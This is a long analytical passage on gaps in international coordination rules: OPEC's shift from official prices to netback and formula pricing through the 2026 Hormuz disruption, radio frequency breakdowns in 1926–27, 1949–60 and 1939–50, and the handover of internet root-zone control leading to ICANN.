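Saudi Arabia restored a single OPEC price by underselling the other members. It kept its output at around 10 million barrels a day and refused to reduce it until prices were realigned on its terms, as The Press reported in *O.P.E.C. deal likely to hold oil price for a year* (1981). With demand falling, a refiner who could get Saudi crude at $32 had little reason to pay several dollars more elsewhere. Iraq gave way in October 1981 and cut its price by $2, to a base of about $34. At the end of the month all the members accepted $34. Saudi Arabia raised its price by $2 and in exchange got a price freeze until the end of 1982. The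 Christian Science Monitor, in *OPEC agrees on $34 oil; pennies more at US pump*, described two years of bickering. The period without an agreed price lasted 31 months if it began with the surcharges of April 1979, or 22 months if it began with the failed meeting that December.

This vacuum was less complete than the one that followed, because buyers still paid official prices, though these differed from country to country. It ended with the return of the old rule, which then lasted about four years. Gramsci had thought an interregnum was unlikely to end in a restoration.

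### Saudi Arabia gives up the official price

High prices encouraged drivers and factories to use less oil and companies to find more of it outside OPEC. OPEC ministers lowered the base price in steps from $34 to $28, but the cuts were not enough to reverse this. By July 1985 OPEC was producing 14.5 million barrels a day, down from 30.9 million in 1979, while non-OPEC producers had reached 22 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Issue of Production Quotas Shelved*. Saudi Arabia bore more of the loss than any other member. Its output fell from 10.3 million barrels a day in 1981 to about 2 million in the summer of 1985, less than half its quota.

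The other members were discounting secretly. Several refused to give OPEC's accountants the information that would show who was cheating, as Time reported in *twinkle twinkle fading star*. The official price was still a rule by the test that Krasner applied to spies who pose as diplomats, because members who broke it tried to hide their discounts.

In September 1985 the Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, told a seminar in Oxford that his country would stop defending the official price. *Saudi Arabia's complex relationship to the oil market* (Haas, 2015) describes this as joining the "netback bandwagon". Saudi Arabia had signed netback contracts with Exxon, Texaco and Mobil for up to 800,000 barrels a day, starting on 1 October, according to a trade survey cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Drop Price of Oil, Report Says*. Other exporters were already using netback, but the official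 price had depended on Saudi restraint, so 1 October 1985 is a reasonable breakdown date.

A netback contract works backwards from the petrol pump. The refiner sells the petrol, heating oil and other products made from a barrel, deducts its costs and an agreed profit, and pays what is left to the exporter. With invented figures:

| Dollars per barrel | Products sell well | Products sell badly |
|---|---|---|
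| Value of the refined products | 30 | 18 |
| Freight | −1 | −1 |
| Refining cost | −2 | −2 |
| Refiner's agreed profit | −1 | −1 |
| Paid to the exporter | 26 | 14 |

The refiner makes a dollar in both columns. The exporter bears the whole $12 fall, so its price drops by 46 percent when product prices drop by 40 percent. Under a fixed price of $26, the refiner would have lost $11 a barrel in the bad case, and would have stopped buying long before its losses grew that large.

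A refiner normally processes more oil only until the next barrel would be unprofitable. Haas points out that netback contracts removed this limit by guaranteeing the refiner's margin. Every extra barrel is then profitable, so the refiner buys as much as its plant can handle. The additional petrol and heating oil push product prices down, and under the contract the crude price falls with them.

Many OPEC countries adopted netback pricing in the last quarter of 1985. Saudi Arabia was offering refiners a guaranteed profit, so an exporter that insisted on an official price could expect to lose its customers. In the first half of 1986 the price of crude fell by more than half, to about $12 a barrel.

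Gately instead attributes the collapse to a decision by Saudi Arabia and its neighbours to win back market share. OPEC's output rose by about 4 million barrels a day between August 1985 and the middle of 1986, and more than half the increase was Saudi. The two explanations are compatible. The extra oil would have lowered prices under any contract, but refiners would have turned much of it away at a fixed official price, whereas netback pricing ensured that they took it.

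The price collapse hurt some exporters far more than others. OPEC's total revenue dropped sharply, but Saudi revenue fell only slightly because the kingdom sold much more oil. Gately's simulations help explain why Saudi Arabia still stopped selling so much. In them, the Gulf producers' 1986 revenue was about the same at $26 a barrel as at $18, but almost 20 percent lower at $10. At $12, even the Saudis could earn more by producing less. Iran approached them that summer about a joint cut, and in early August OPEC agreed in Geneva to restrict output.

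### The $18 price

In December 1986 OPEC went back to fixed prices. It set a production ceiling of 15.8 million barrels a day and an official price that averaged $18 a barrel. Early in 1987 the four American companies that had been Saudi Arabia's partners in Aramco, its national oil company, agreed to buy at that price and gave up netback pricing.

By March the official price was becoming hard to maintain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Losing Grip on Oil Prices*. Many refiners refused to sign long-term contracts at $18 because they expected cheaper oil. Nigeria was reportedly offering large discounts. Qatar's official price was so high that it could sell only a fraction of its quota. To prop up the price, Saudi Arabia had cut its output to about 2.5 million barrels a day, below its quota of 4.1 million. It had tried to escape this position in 1985.

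The attempt partly succeeded, since crude traded near $18 for much of 1987. But fewer and fewer exporters used the official price in their invoices. In November 1988 OPEC oil was selling for $12 to $15, while $18 remained as a "target price", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Saudis opt for OPEC unity and shelve pricing proposal*. Ministers raised the target to $21 in July 1990. A target may guide production decisions, but it does not set the price a refiner pays for a cargo, so the $18 price only appeared to end the vacuum in price-setting.

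### Formula pricing

The pricing rule that lasted came from outside OPEC, when Mexico's state oil company, PEMEX, adopted a market-related formula in 1986. According to the Oxford Institute, Mexican officials had never wanted netback pricing because haggling with each buyer over refining costs and yields was opaque and invited corruption.

The formula needs only two numbers. Fattouh (2010), in *An Anatomy of the Oil Pricing Regime*, writes it as

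P<sub>x</sub> = P<sub>R</sub> ± D

where P<sub>x</sub> is the price of the crude for sale, P<sub>R</sub> is the price of a benchmark crude such as Brent from the North Sea, and D is a differential that the seller adjusts from time to time for quality and demand. If the benchmark is at $15 and the differential is minus $1.50, the buyer pays $13.50. The contract also says which day's benchmark counts. For Saudi oil going to the United States, it can be the average over ten days around delivery, some 40 to 50 days after loading.

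The exporter still bears the risk that crude will become cheaper during the voyage, but the refiner no longer has a guaranteed margin. If petrol prices fall faster than the benchmark, the refiner loses money and buys less. Netback pricing had removed this check on refiners' purchases.

Other exporters had good reasons to copy Mexico. The formula kept the price of an OPEC crude close to that of competing crudes in the same region, so a country that used it would not be left, like Qatar, with oil too expensive to sell. No member had to cut production to defend a fixed price, and an exporter could adopt the formula without waiting for an OPEC meeting. The formula did need a benchmark price. Fattouh explains that by the mid-1980s many independent buyers and sellers were trading at prices that others could follow, because nationalisation had cut the big companies off from much of their own crude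 and new producers had appeared outside OPEC.

| Event | Date | Months since breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| First Saudi netback contracts take effect (breakdown) | 1 October 1985 | 0 |
| Crude falls to about $12 | July 1986 | 9 |
| OPEC agrees in Geneva to restrict output | August 1986 | 10 |
| OPEC adopts the $18 price (false ending) | December 1986 | 14 |
| Refiners resist $18 and Saudi output falls again | March 1987 | 17 |
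| Formula pricing is the main method (settled practice) | During 1988 | 27 to 39 |

PEMEX's first use of the formula is too early to count as the start of settled practice, because OPEC tried a fixed price afterwards. Fattouh gives just a year, 1988, for when the formula became dominant, so the vacuum's length can only be given as a range. The exporters never adopted a common text, so there is no date of agreement or legal force. If only treaties counted, the vacuum would still be open after 41 years.

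### Is a market price a rule?

Even when the market sets the oil price, private companies help govern it by assessing what it is. Most crude is sold in private deals, so there is no public price to look up. Price-reporting agencies, chiefly Platts and Argus, work out the benchmarks from bids, offers, completed deals and other information their journalists gather. Two agencies can publish different prices for the same benchmark. The Oxford Institute calls the slogan that markets should rule "meaningless" unless one specifies which market.

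Platts makes many decisions in running Dubai, its benchmark for the Middle East. Traders buy and sell lots of 25,000 barrels during a set period each day. When two parties have completed 20 such trades, the seller must deliver a 500,000-barrel cargo from a list of approved crudes. Platts chooses which crudes are on the list and how to adjust for their quality. Buyers and sellers use the resulting price for about 18 million barrels a day, according to The Standard's *Iran war puts Middle East Dubai oil benchmark under stress*. This market has shared rules and a body that makes and applies them, but that body is a private company whose power comes from the contracts that refer to its prices.

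The objection is right that some accountability was lost. OPEC's ministers could be blamed for a price of $34, but nobody decides the level of a benchmark. The main contract for US crude rose from $24.64 on 7 January 2000 to $34.13 on 7 March, and was back down to $23.85 on 10 April. The Oxford Institute blamed such swings partly on thin markets that powerful traders could squeeze, and it called for fundamental reform. Benchmark pricing has serious defects, as floating currencies do, but it is still a shared method. A trade without one would look more like the Persian Gulf in 1945, when buyers and sellers worked out each price from scratch.

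### The benchmarks in the 2026 war

The formula system had already outlasted OPEC's administered prices when Fattouh wrote in 2010. Its hardest test began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and most tankers stopped using the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Three of the five crudes on the Dubai list load inside the strait. On 2 March, S&P Global (2026), which owns Platts, announced that sellers could no longer deliver crude that had to pass through the strait.

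Platts normally changes its rules slowly. In January 2026, after a consultation that S&P Global had opened the previous April, Platts removed a rule that kept its assessment of Murban, an Abu Dhabi crude, from falling below Dubai. On 20 March, S&P Global announced that Platts would restore the rule to get as much deliverable oil as possible into the benchmark.

The emergency rules allowed publication of a Dubai price to continue, but the price came under suspicion. It reached nearly $170 a barrel in March. The trading arm of TotalEnergies bought 77 of the 82 cargoes that sellers delivered through the Platts process that month. Some traders called the benchmark effectively broken and stopped using it, and several Asian refiners began to price their American crude against Brent instead. This was a serious failure of one benchmark, but the refiners were still using the formula, with Brent as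 P<sub>R</sub>.

Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, then switched to the damaged benchmark, pricing its oil at Platts Dubai plus or minus a differential from 1 November 2026, as IENE's *Oil Traders Set to Wind Down UAE Exchange Positions* (2026) reports. It had previously used Murban futures, which trade on an exchange set up to make that crude a global benchmark. In August, Saudi Aramco offered some cargoes outside the strait through private negotiations, which MarineLink's *Saudi Aramco Offers Crude Outside Hormuz* (2026) called a rare move. The war has strained the pricing system and made oil expensive, with Brent above $117 at the start of November, but exporters have not abandoned the formula.

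OPEC is in worse shape than the benchmarks. The United Arab Emirates left in May 2026 after nearly 60 years. OPEC+, which also includes Russia, met on 29 November and failed to agree on how to set output targets for 2027. Iraq disputed an assessment of its production capacity and has warned that it may leave if its quota does not rise, according to *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026). Delegates said the existing targets would stay in force for the first quarter of 2027, so the quota system has not yet lapsed.

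Quotas limit how much each member produces, and since 1988 they have been separate from the method of pricing a cargo. The Emirates left the quota system in May and adopted the Dubai formula in November. If Iraq leaves too, the breakdown of the quota system may need its own date, but buyers and sellers will still have to price Iraqi cargoes, most likely at a benchmark plus or minus a differential.

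## How long did radio frequencies go without enforceable rules?

Radio stations need shared rules more than oil traders do, because a station cannot reach its listeners while a neighbour transmits on the same frequency. Broadcasters lost their rules three times. The American episode, in 1926–27, was a breakdown of national rules, so it doesn't count as an international vacuum, though a small understanding with Canada also broke down. The other two episodes involved treaties among North American countries and among European countries.

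| | United States | North America | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | 8 July 1926 | 29 March 1949 | September 1939 |
| Agreement | 23 February 1927 (7½ months) | 15 November 1950 (about 20 months) | 15 September 1948 (108 months) |
| Legal force | 23 February 1927 (7½ months) | 19 April 1960 (almost 133 months) | 15 March 1950 (126 months) |
| Settled practice | June 1927 to November 1928 (11 to 28 months) | No gap except in Cuba, where it lasted at least 20 months | 15 March 1950 for most countries (126 months) |

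### Two stations on one frequency

In December 1899 the US Navy reported that when a third station transmits within range of two others, their signals become "confused and unintelligible". Tenhula and Frank (2025), in *The Untold History of "Harmful Interference"*, quote the report as an early description of interference. Governments made rules against interference for about forty years before they defined "harmful interference" in 1947. Their 1938 regulations used the word "interference" more than 75 times without defining it.

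A broadcasting station sends out a steady wave, the carrier, and varies it to convey speech or music. A receiver that picks up two carriers of slightly different frequency also produces a tone at the difference between them. If two stations share a frequency and one is off by 500 cycles a second, listeners hear a whistle near the B above middle C over both programmes. White's *A Little Bit of Anarchy* cites a 1927 study in which a third to a half of American stations were more than 500 cycles off. The whistle carries much farther than the programme, so officials kept stations that shared one of the better frequencies at least half a continent apart. Interference gets worse after dark, when the upper atmosphere reflects these waves back to the ground hundreds of miles away.

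Even bitter rivals therefore gain from a plan that separates them. Suppose stations A and B serve neighbouring cities and can choose between two frequencies, of which the lower one covers more ground. With invented figures, each cell gives A's audience and then B's, in thousands of listeners:

| | B on the lower frequency | B on the higher frequency |
|---|---|---|
| A on the lower frequency | 20 and 20 | 100 and 70 |
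| A on the higher frequency | 70 and 100 | 15 and 15 |

Once A and B are on different frequencies, neither has a reason to move. The station with 70,000 listeners has the less desirable frequency, but it would have only 20,000 if it moved to the lower one while the other was still there. A plan that assigns them different frequencies therefore largely enforces itself. Choosing a plan is harder, because each station wants the lower frequency and may stay on it in the hope that the other will leave. Krasner has argued that the more powerful side in such contests usually gets the plan it prefers.

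Power limits aren't self-enforcing in the same way. A station gains listeners by transmitting at higher power whether or not its rival does the same, and if both do it, they pay for more electricity and interfere with each other as much as before. A frequency plan is also fragile when there are more stations than usable frequencies, because stations that get a poor frequency or none have little to lose by ignoring the plan.

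### The American breakdown of 1926

Congress wrote the Radio Act of 1912 for wireless telegraphy, eight years before commercial broadcasting began. Stations needed a licence from the secretary of commerce, but the act did not clearly allow him to refuse one. In practice Herbert Hoover, who held the post in the 1920s, assigned each broadcaster a frequency, a power and hours of operation. A federal appeals court ruled in 1923 that he had to license every qualified applicant, although he could still choose the frequency and the hours. In October 1925, with about 520 stations on the air and the band full, he stopped issuing licences despite the ruling.

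Broadcasters mostly went along with this, and their cooperation weakened the case for a new law. Hoover asked Congress year after year, starting in 1922, to pass one. He later recalled that committee members kept telling him, "it is working well, so why bother?" (Hazlett 1990, *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*).

The system broke down after a dispute with the Zenith Radio Corporation. The company's Chicago station, WJAZ, could broadcast for only two hours a week, on Thursdays from 10 p.m. to midnight, on a frequency it shared with a Denver station. It moved without permission to 910 kilocycles, one of six frequencies that the United States had left to Canada under a gentlemen's agreement. The government prosecuted Zenith, and the first count concerned a broadcast on 19 December 1925. Judge Wilkerson ruled for the company on 16 April 1926 because Hoover had no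 legal authority to dictate a station's frequency or hours.

Hoover turned to Congress. The House had passed a radio bill in March and the Senate passed a different one on 2 July, but Congress adjourned until December without reconciling them. On 8 July the acting attorney general, William Donovan, advised Hoover that he could not control frequencies, power or hours, and that he had to license anyone whose station was ready to go on the air. The breakdown is best dated to Donovan's opinion, because from that day the government disclaimed any power to enforce its assignments. Counting from the Zenith ruling would make the gap almost three months longer.

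### Restraint, then a rush

Hoover asked stations to keep their frequencies and power and to stay off Canada's frequencies, and for a few months most did. Several New York stations did move to better frequencies in July, though one of them, WHAP, chose a frequency between two regular channels to limit interference with its neighbours. WBBM in Chicago announced an increase from 1,500 to 10,000 watts and then backed down, perhaps because a listeners' group had called a strike against stations that moved or raised their power. Some people took this restraint as proof that radio needed little regulation.

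It didn't last through the winter, as White's totals show:

| Changes since 1 July 1926 | By mid-October | By late February 1927 |
|---|---|---|
| New stations | 63 | 221 |
| Stations that raised their power | 63 | 197 |
| Stations that changed frequency | 62 | 111 |

The prospect of a new law encouraged restraint at first and then a rush. In the summer, an owner who built a station or took someone else's frequency risked losing it under the next regulator. When Congress returned in December, a proposal to stop new licences gave owners a reason to get on the air before it passed, and 31 new stations started up in the last two weeks of the year. By then whistling interference had spread to the better frequencies, and sales of the more expensive receivers were falling because they could no longer pick up distant stations.

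The breakdown also affected Canada. WKBW in Buffalo moved to 850 kilocycles, next to the Toronto station CFCA on 840, and CFCA complained that its listeners outside the city could no longer hear it properly. WKBW answered that the interference was minor and that it was breaking no American law. Canada's government had CFCA exchange frequencies with an Ottawa station, but the two changed back a month later. The gentlemen's agreement had depended on Hoover's ability to keep American stations on their assigned frequencies, and once he lost it, the Canadians had nobody in Washington who could order WKBW to move.

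### The Oak Leaves ruling and the Radio Act

A Chicago court offered another way out. WGN, which belonged to the *Chicago Tribune*, broadcast on 990 kilocycles. In September 1926 WGES, the station of the Oak Leaves company, moved from 1200 to 950, and WGN sued. The defendants argued that a gap of 40 kilocycles was enough and blamed any remaining interference on listeners' poor receivers. The court issued a temporary injunction on 9 October and upheld it in November. (Hazlett's article gives the date as 17 November, but Clemson University's *The Political Spectrum* (2015), a set of his slides, reproduces a newspaper report of the ruling dated the 12th.)

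Judge Francis Wilson had no radio precedent to follow, so he drew on trade-name law, which can give a business a right to a name the public associates with it, and water law, which protects earlier users of a stream against later ones. He reasoned that WGN had the better claim because it had used its frequency first and had spent money and time teaching listeners where to find it. He told the Oak Leaves station to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from that frequency.

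President Coolidge signed the Radio Act on 23 February 1927, seven and a half months after Donovan's opinion. It created a five-member Federal Radio Commission, which could license stations if doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Because the act was a national statute, the text Congress had agreed needed only the president's signature to become binding law.

Interference continued after the law was signed because 733 stations were still broadcasting. The commission sent stations back to the frequencies that Hoover's department had assigned them and required nearby stations in large cities to stay 50 kilocycles apart, the same distance Judge Wilson had chosen. It issued licences for only 60 days at a time. Its first general reassignment of frequencies took effect on 15 June 1927 but left too many stations on the air. The commission forced 89 stations to close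 and made others share hours. A more thorough reallocation took effect on 11 November 1928 and reserved 40 frequencies mainly for single powerful stations at night. The legal gap lasted seven and a half months, but the disruption for listeners lasted somewhere between 11 and 28 months, depending on how much interference they would put up with.

### What caused the chaos?

In the usual account, unregulated broadcasters interfered with one another's signals until the government stepped in. The Supreme Court endorsed this account in 1943 and again in 1969. In the 1943 opinion, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the spectrum is "simply not large enough to accommodate everybody". The Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* describes much the same sequence of court rulings, widespread interference and rescue by Congress.

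The economist Ronald Coase attacked this reasoning in 1959. He pointed out that almost every resource is scarce, yet nobody concludes that the government must choose who may use each one. If one person grows wheat on a field while another parks cars there, the result is also chaos, and the remedy is to give someone an exclusive right to the field. A station with an exclusive right to a frequency could likewise keep intruders out, and a sale would move the frequency to whoever valued it most. In Coase's view, Congress licensed stations because it had misunderstood the problem.

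Hazlett agrees with Coase's economics but rejects his history. He argues that lawmakers understood property rights because they could see a market in frequencies operating. Buyers of a station expected the Commerce Department to transfer its licence too, and a department lawyer explained the practice to senators early in 1926. That September AT&T sold the New York station WEAF to the Radio Corporation of America for $1 million, of which $800,000 was for its frequency. The breakdown was then two months old and no federal official could defend the buyer's claim to the frequency, so the buyer must have expected that claim to count under whatever rules came next.

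Hazlett argues that Congress passed the Radio Act to stop courts from turning such claims into property. He says the act protected large broadcasters from new competitors and gave politicians influence over broadcasters. As evidence, he cites the commission's decision in April 1927 not to make room for more stations by widening the broadcast band. The official reason was that listeners would have needed new receivers. Hazlett answers that listeners who were happy with their old sets could have kept them.

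Hazlett also holds Hoover responsible for the chaos. In a later book, excerpted in Overcoming Bias' *Hazlett's Political Spectrum*, he writes that Hoover "created a problem in order to solve it". Hoover did want a new law, and he sought Donovan's opinion instead of appealing against the Zenith ruling. But he also pleaded with stations to stay where they were, which he would have been unlikely to do if he wanted disorder. An appeal would have needed the Justice Department, whose acting head had just concluded that the judge was right. Hoover may well have seen that disorder would help his bill, but the evidence that he set out to cause it is weak.

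Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, accept that Hazlett has disproved Coase's version but dispute his account of the motives. They find that lawmakers repeatedly raised the fear that a few owners would control what Americans heard. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas argued that if a trust bought every newspaper, rivals could start new ones, but if it bought the stations, the public would be helpless because the band had no room for others. Senator James Couzens worried that one company could buy up a whole district. The act also barred foreigners from holding licences, which reduced the number of possible buyers for a station and so is hard to explain as a favour to the owners. But private gain and public purpose can lead to the same vote, and speeches in Congress are poor evidence of a lawmaker's motive.

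Jackson (2023), in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, also objects on technical grounds, arguing that private rights would have brought more stations to cities at the expense of rural listeners because of how signals carried on the frequencies then in use and how crude the equipment was. Farmers far from cities relied on distant stations, which became harder to hear with every station added on the same frequencies.

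Appeal courts might eventually have ended the vacuum without Congress, state by state, but probably not by February 1927. Hazlett argues that courts were already restoring order, and stations elsewhere did file similar suits after Oak Leaves. But new stations appeared faster after the October injunction than before it, which suggests that order was not returning. Hazlett also concedes that one trial court could not settle the question for the country.

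### North America, 1949–60

The North American countries first shared out the medium-wave band, now usually called AM, in a treaty of December 1937. Ratification problems kept it from taking effect until 29 March 1941. It ran for five years, with no provision for automatic renewal. With two months left, the governments signed an interim agreement that kept the same principles and gave Cuba 18 priority assignments. That agreement was due to expire on 29 March 1949. McNaughten (1951), in *The Third North American Regional Broadcasting Agreement*, reports that preparations for a replacement fell behind schedule and the date passed without one.

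Canada, Mexico and the United States, three of the four main countries, informally agreed to keep to the expired terms, and this interim arrangement took over at once. Cuba did not, and authorised stations that those terms would have ruled out. The vacuum therefore affected Cuban stations and the foreign stations whose frequencies they used.

When a new conference opened in Montreal in September 1949, Cuba wanted to keep the stations it had added since the agreement expired, and the United States wanted the old allocation back. The conference adjourned in December so the two countries could settle the dispute themselves. They talked for two months in Havana without success, and agreed only a few weeks before the final session closed in Washington in November 1950. Cuba had improved its bargaining position by filling frequencies while no agreement was in force. No body had the authority to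 order Cuba's stations back to their old places, as the Federal Radio Commission could with U.S. stations in 1927.

Cuba's location made its problem worse. The agreement gave some countries priority on "clear" channels, which they could use with few restrictions. The United States had 25 of these, Canada seven and Mexico six. At night, no other country could put a station on such a channel within 650 miles of the border of the country with priority. All of Cuba lies within 650 miles of Florida, so the rule would have kept every Cuban station off the 25 American channels after dark. Cuba and the Dominican Republic each signed with a reservation about this rule.

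Mexico joined the talks only in September 1950 and walked out on 18 October, saying that the draft left 75 percent of its technical needs unmet. It asked the other delegations to consider spacing stations 9 kilocycles apart instead of 10, which would have raised the number of channels between 540 and 1600 kilocycles from 107 to 118. The extra channels would have eased the dispute, but the delegates did not think they knew enough to fit some 3,000 stations into the narrower spacing. They promised to study it before the next conference.

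Canada, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, the United States, the Bahamas and Jamaica signed the new agreement on 15 November 1950. It would take effect fifteen days after three of the four largest countries had ratified it. With Mexico out of the agreement, all three of the others had to ratify, so any one of them could delay it. When McNaughten wrote a few months later, none had ratified.

The US Senate delayed the agreement for most of the decade. Owners of powerful American stations objected to what it gave Cuba, and stations with daytime-only licences wanted longer hours than it would allow. The Senate consented in February 1960, and the agreement entered into force on 19 April (State Department, *North American regional broadcasting, agreement and final protocol*, 1960). By then Mexico had signed a separate agreement with the United States.

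The gap of almost 133 months before legal force therefore reflects the Senate's delay more than conditions on the airwaves. Canada and the United States had a rule to follow from the day the old agreement expired. Cuba had none until at least November 1950, and its stations came into line sometime in the years after that, if they all did.

### Europe, 1939–50

Before the Second World War, European stations followed a plan that governments had adopted in Lucerne in 1933. Delegates drew up a successor at Montreux in the spring of 1939, but war broke out before it was due to take effect, and stations never adopted it. September 1939 is the natural date for the breakdown, though it marks the end of cooperation between governments more than a decision about radio.

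The postwar conference met in Copenhagen in 1948. Its proceedings, published by His Majesty's Stationery Office in *European Broadcasting Convention* (1950), refer to "the present chaotic conditions in the field of broadcasting". Yet Italy described the frequencies it was using as those of the Lucerne plan, so the old rule still guided some stations fifteen years after its adoption. Portugal instead based its claim to an exclusive frequency on the Montreux plan, which had promised it one but never took effect.

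Twenty-five delegations signed the convention and its plan on 15 September 1948. The plan listed each station's frequency and maximum power, and most stations had to share a frequency. The medium-wave channels were mostly 9 kilocycles apart, a spacing that North American delegates found too uncertain two years later. No medium-wave station could exceed 150 kilowatts. Some stations had to use directional aerials, which cut the power they sent towards a station on the same frequency to about a tenth.

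The convention set the changeover for 2 a.m. Greenwich time on 15 March 1950. A common hour made sense because a station that moved early would have landed on a frequency still in use. The Byelorussian delegation thought the eighteen-month wait was too long and preferred the autumn of 1949. The conference did not wait for a new worldwide list of frequencies to be ready before starting the European plan, because it feared prolonging the disorder.

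Many countries disliked the frequencies they were assigned. Low frequencies were the most sought after, and Greece complained that its main station would move up from 601 to 728 kilocycles, even though the country is mountainous and its soil conducts radio waves badly. ITU's *European Broadcasting Convention* (1948) shows that Austria, Egypt, Iceland, Sweden, Syria and Turkey took part but did not sign. Egypt and Syria protested that the conference had put the final version of the plan together in its last week and adopted it without proper technical study. Iceland said that its shared frequencies would leave half the country without a workable service.

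Spain was absent, so the power limits did not bind its stations. Denmark had to share 1430 kilocycles with a station in Madrid. Before the plan started, Denmark reserved the right to raise its own transmitter from 70 to 150 kilowatts if necessary, preparing for a contest over transmitter power that a plan has trouble preventing.

Germany was the largest gap in the plan. Each occupation zone received enough frequencies for a single programme, and American troops received one shared frequency for their own broadcasts. The United States announced that it would not carry out the plan in its zone. That refusal released the Soviet Union from its promise to apply the plan in Germany, which it had made on the condition that the other occupying powers did the same. It also allowed Britain to make its own adjustments, a right it had reserved in case one of the others refused.

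Even so, 15 March 1950 is a reasonable date for settled practice, because most of Europe's governments had accepted the plan and it remained the basis for medium-wave broadcasting until a new plan replaced it in 1978. If the vacuum began in September 1939, it lasted ten and a half years. For more than half of that time, the governments concerned were at war and could not have met to negotiate frequencies. They agreed on a plan 40 months after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and put it into effect 58 months after the surrender.

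## Was there ever a gap in control of internet names and addresses?

Every internet name needs a single owner, and internet users have always had a shared list of which name leads where. In 1998 a private corporation began to take over the list from a computer scientist who worked under US government contracts, and in 2016 the US government gave up its oversight of that corporation. Both changes set off bitter arguments about who should be in charge, but neither left a gap, because the same list stayed in use throughout. An analyst who picked the wrong starting event could mistake the first handover for a vacuum of anywhere from two to fifty months.

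### Why there is only one root

Computers on the internet find one another by number, such as 98.37.241.30, and the domain name system (DNS) lets people use names instead. When someone types www.example.org, a program called a resolver, which the user's internet provider usually runs, works through the name from right to left. It queries a root server to find the servers for .org, queries one of those to find the server for example.org, and gets the number for www.example.org from that server.

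The root servers hold copies of the root zone, the list of every top-level domain (.org, .com, .fr and so on) with the addresses of its servers. In 1998 there were thirteen root servers. Network Solutions, a company in Virginia, ran the "A" server, which held the master copy, and the other twelve copied it daily, according to *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998). This policy statement, usually called the White Paper, came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department.

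If two root zones listed different servers for .org, the same link could take two people to different places. A resolver cannot choose between conflicting answers and accepts the first it receives, as the Internet Architecture Board's *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) explains. The board, a committee of senior internet engineers, considered whether two authorities could share a domain if one assigned names with an odd number of characters and the other assigned names with an even number. They could do so only if they first agreed on that division, and they would then be running one list together.

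No law makes a resolver use a particular root. Its operator loads the root servers' addresses from a file, which is often years out of date, and so in effect chooses whom to trust. Almost all operators choose the same root because their customers want to reach everyone else. The single root is therefore largely self-enforcing, but also hard to move.

Some engineers thought the board had overstated its case. On NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, one critic wanted the memo renamed a "political comment". Several rival root networks were already running and the internet still worked, which is evidence against the claim that a second root is technically impossible. But few people used the rivals, so a conflict could harm only a few. NTIA had noted in 1998 that only a fraction of internet users could see the names in such systems.

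### Postel, the fee and the plan for seven domains

Jon Postel was a graduate student in Los Angeles when he took on the list of names and addresses for the ARPANET, the US Defense Department network from which the internet grew. He kept the list for more than 25 years, mostly at the University of Southern California, under contracts with the department's research agency. His work came to be called the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). NTIA described IANA as "a function more than an entity", and it had no charter or legal existence.

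US officials said his authority came from the contracts. In *DNS*, a message written the week the White Paper came out, Mayo (1998) replied that IANA's authority "comes from below", not from the "meagre funding" in a defence contract. Both were partly right. The contracts paid for the work, but the list had an effect only because network operators habitually used it.

Network Solutions handled the commercial side, registering names in .com, .org and .net, first come, first served, under an agreement with the National Science Foundation that ran until 30 September 1998. Registration was free until September 1995, when the foundation let the company charge $50 a year for the first two years. Of each $50, $15 went into a fund for the internet's "intellectual infrastructure", which became the subject of a lawsuit. The fee turned a clerical service into a monopoly, and customers began to demand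 competition.

In May 1996, Postel proposed creating up to 50 new registries, each running up to three new top-level domains, for a maximum of 150. Many engineers objected, and that September IANA and the Internet Society, a non-profit association, set up a committee to find a plan people could accept. Two UN agencies, the World Intellectual Property Organization and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), took part. The committee settled on seven new domains, in which competing companies would sell names. Owners of names would have to accept mediation and arbitration if a trademark holder complained.

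Supporters signed the plan in Geneva on 1 May 1997, but the US government never accepted it. According to NTIA's account, critics said that the timetable was too fast, that engineers had dominated the process, that businesses had had too little say, and that the plan failed to solve the competition problem and placed new burdens on trademark owners. On 1 July President Clinton directed the Commerce Department to privatise the system in a different way.

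The best evidence of a vacuum comes from the spring of 1997. In March, name.space, a company with a rival root, asked Network Solutions to add its domains to the main root. Network Solutions asked IANA for instructions, and IANA's lawyer answered that IANA had no authority over Network Solutions. On 25 June the National Science Foundation told Network Solutions to add no new top-level domains while the government deliberated. A federal appeals court described these events in *Name.Space v. Network Solutions* (2000).

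For some weeks nobody would admit to having the power to add a domain. But Network Solutions didn't add any on its own, and the existing root zone kept working. The foundation's order then served as an interim rule that no new domains be added. It lasted almost 41 months, until the new corporation's board chose seven domains in November 2000. The delay hurt would-be competitors, and Network Solutions profited from it.

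### Postel's test and the founding of ICANN

On 28 January 1998 Postel emailed the operators of the other root servers and asked them to copy the root zone from a machine at his institute instead of from Network Solutions. Eight of the twelve did so. Ira Magaziner, the White House adviser in charge of internet policy, demanded that Postel undo the change, and he did within days. Postel called it a test, but the timing, two days before the government published its own plan, suggests it was also a show of strength.

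For those few days the internet had two master copies of its root zone, but they were identical, so no user noticed. If Postel had added the seven Geneva domains to his copy, an address ending in .web would have worked through eight of the servers and failed through the rest, breaking the rule that everyone shares one list. He did show that most of the operators would follow him without asking Washington, which supports Mayo's view of his authority. But he gave way when Washington objected, which supports the other view.

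The government's draft, NTIA's *A Proposal to Improve Technical Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), became known as the Green Paper. It called for a new non-profit corporation to run the system, but the US government would itself have added up to five top-level domains in the meantime. The proposal drew more than 650 comments. Many foreign critics objected to the United States setting rules for everybody, and the final White Paper of 10 June, which had no legal force, dropped most of the detail. In it, the government invited "Internet stakeholders" to form the corporation themselves and promised to recognise it if it met four principles (stability, competition, private bottom-up coordination and representation), with stability taking priority.

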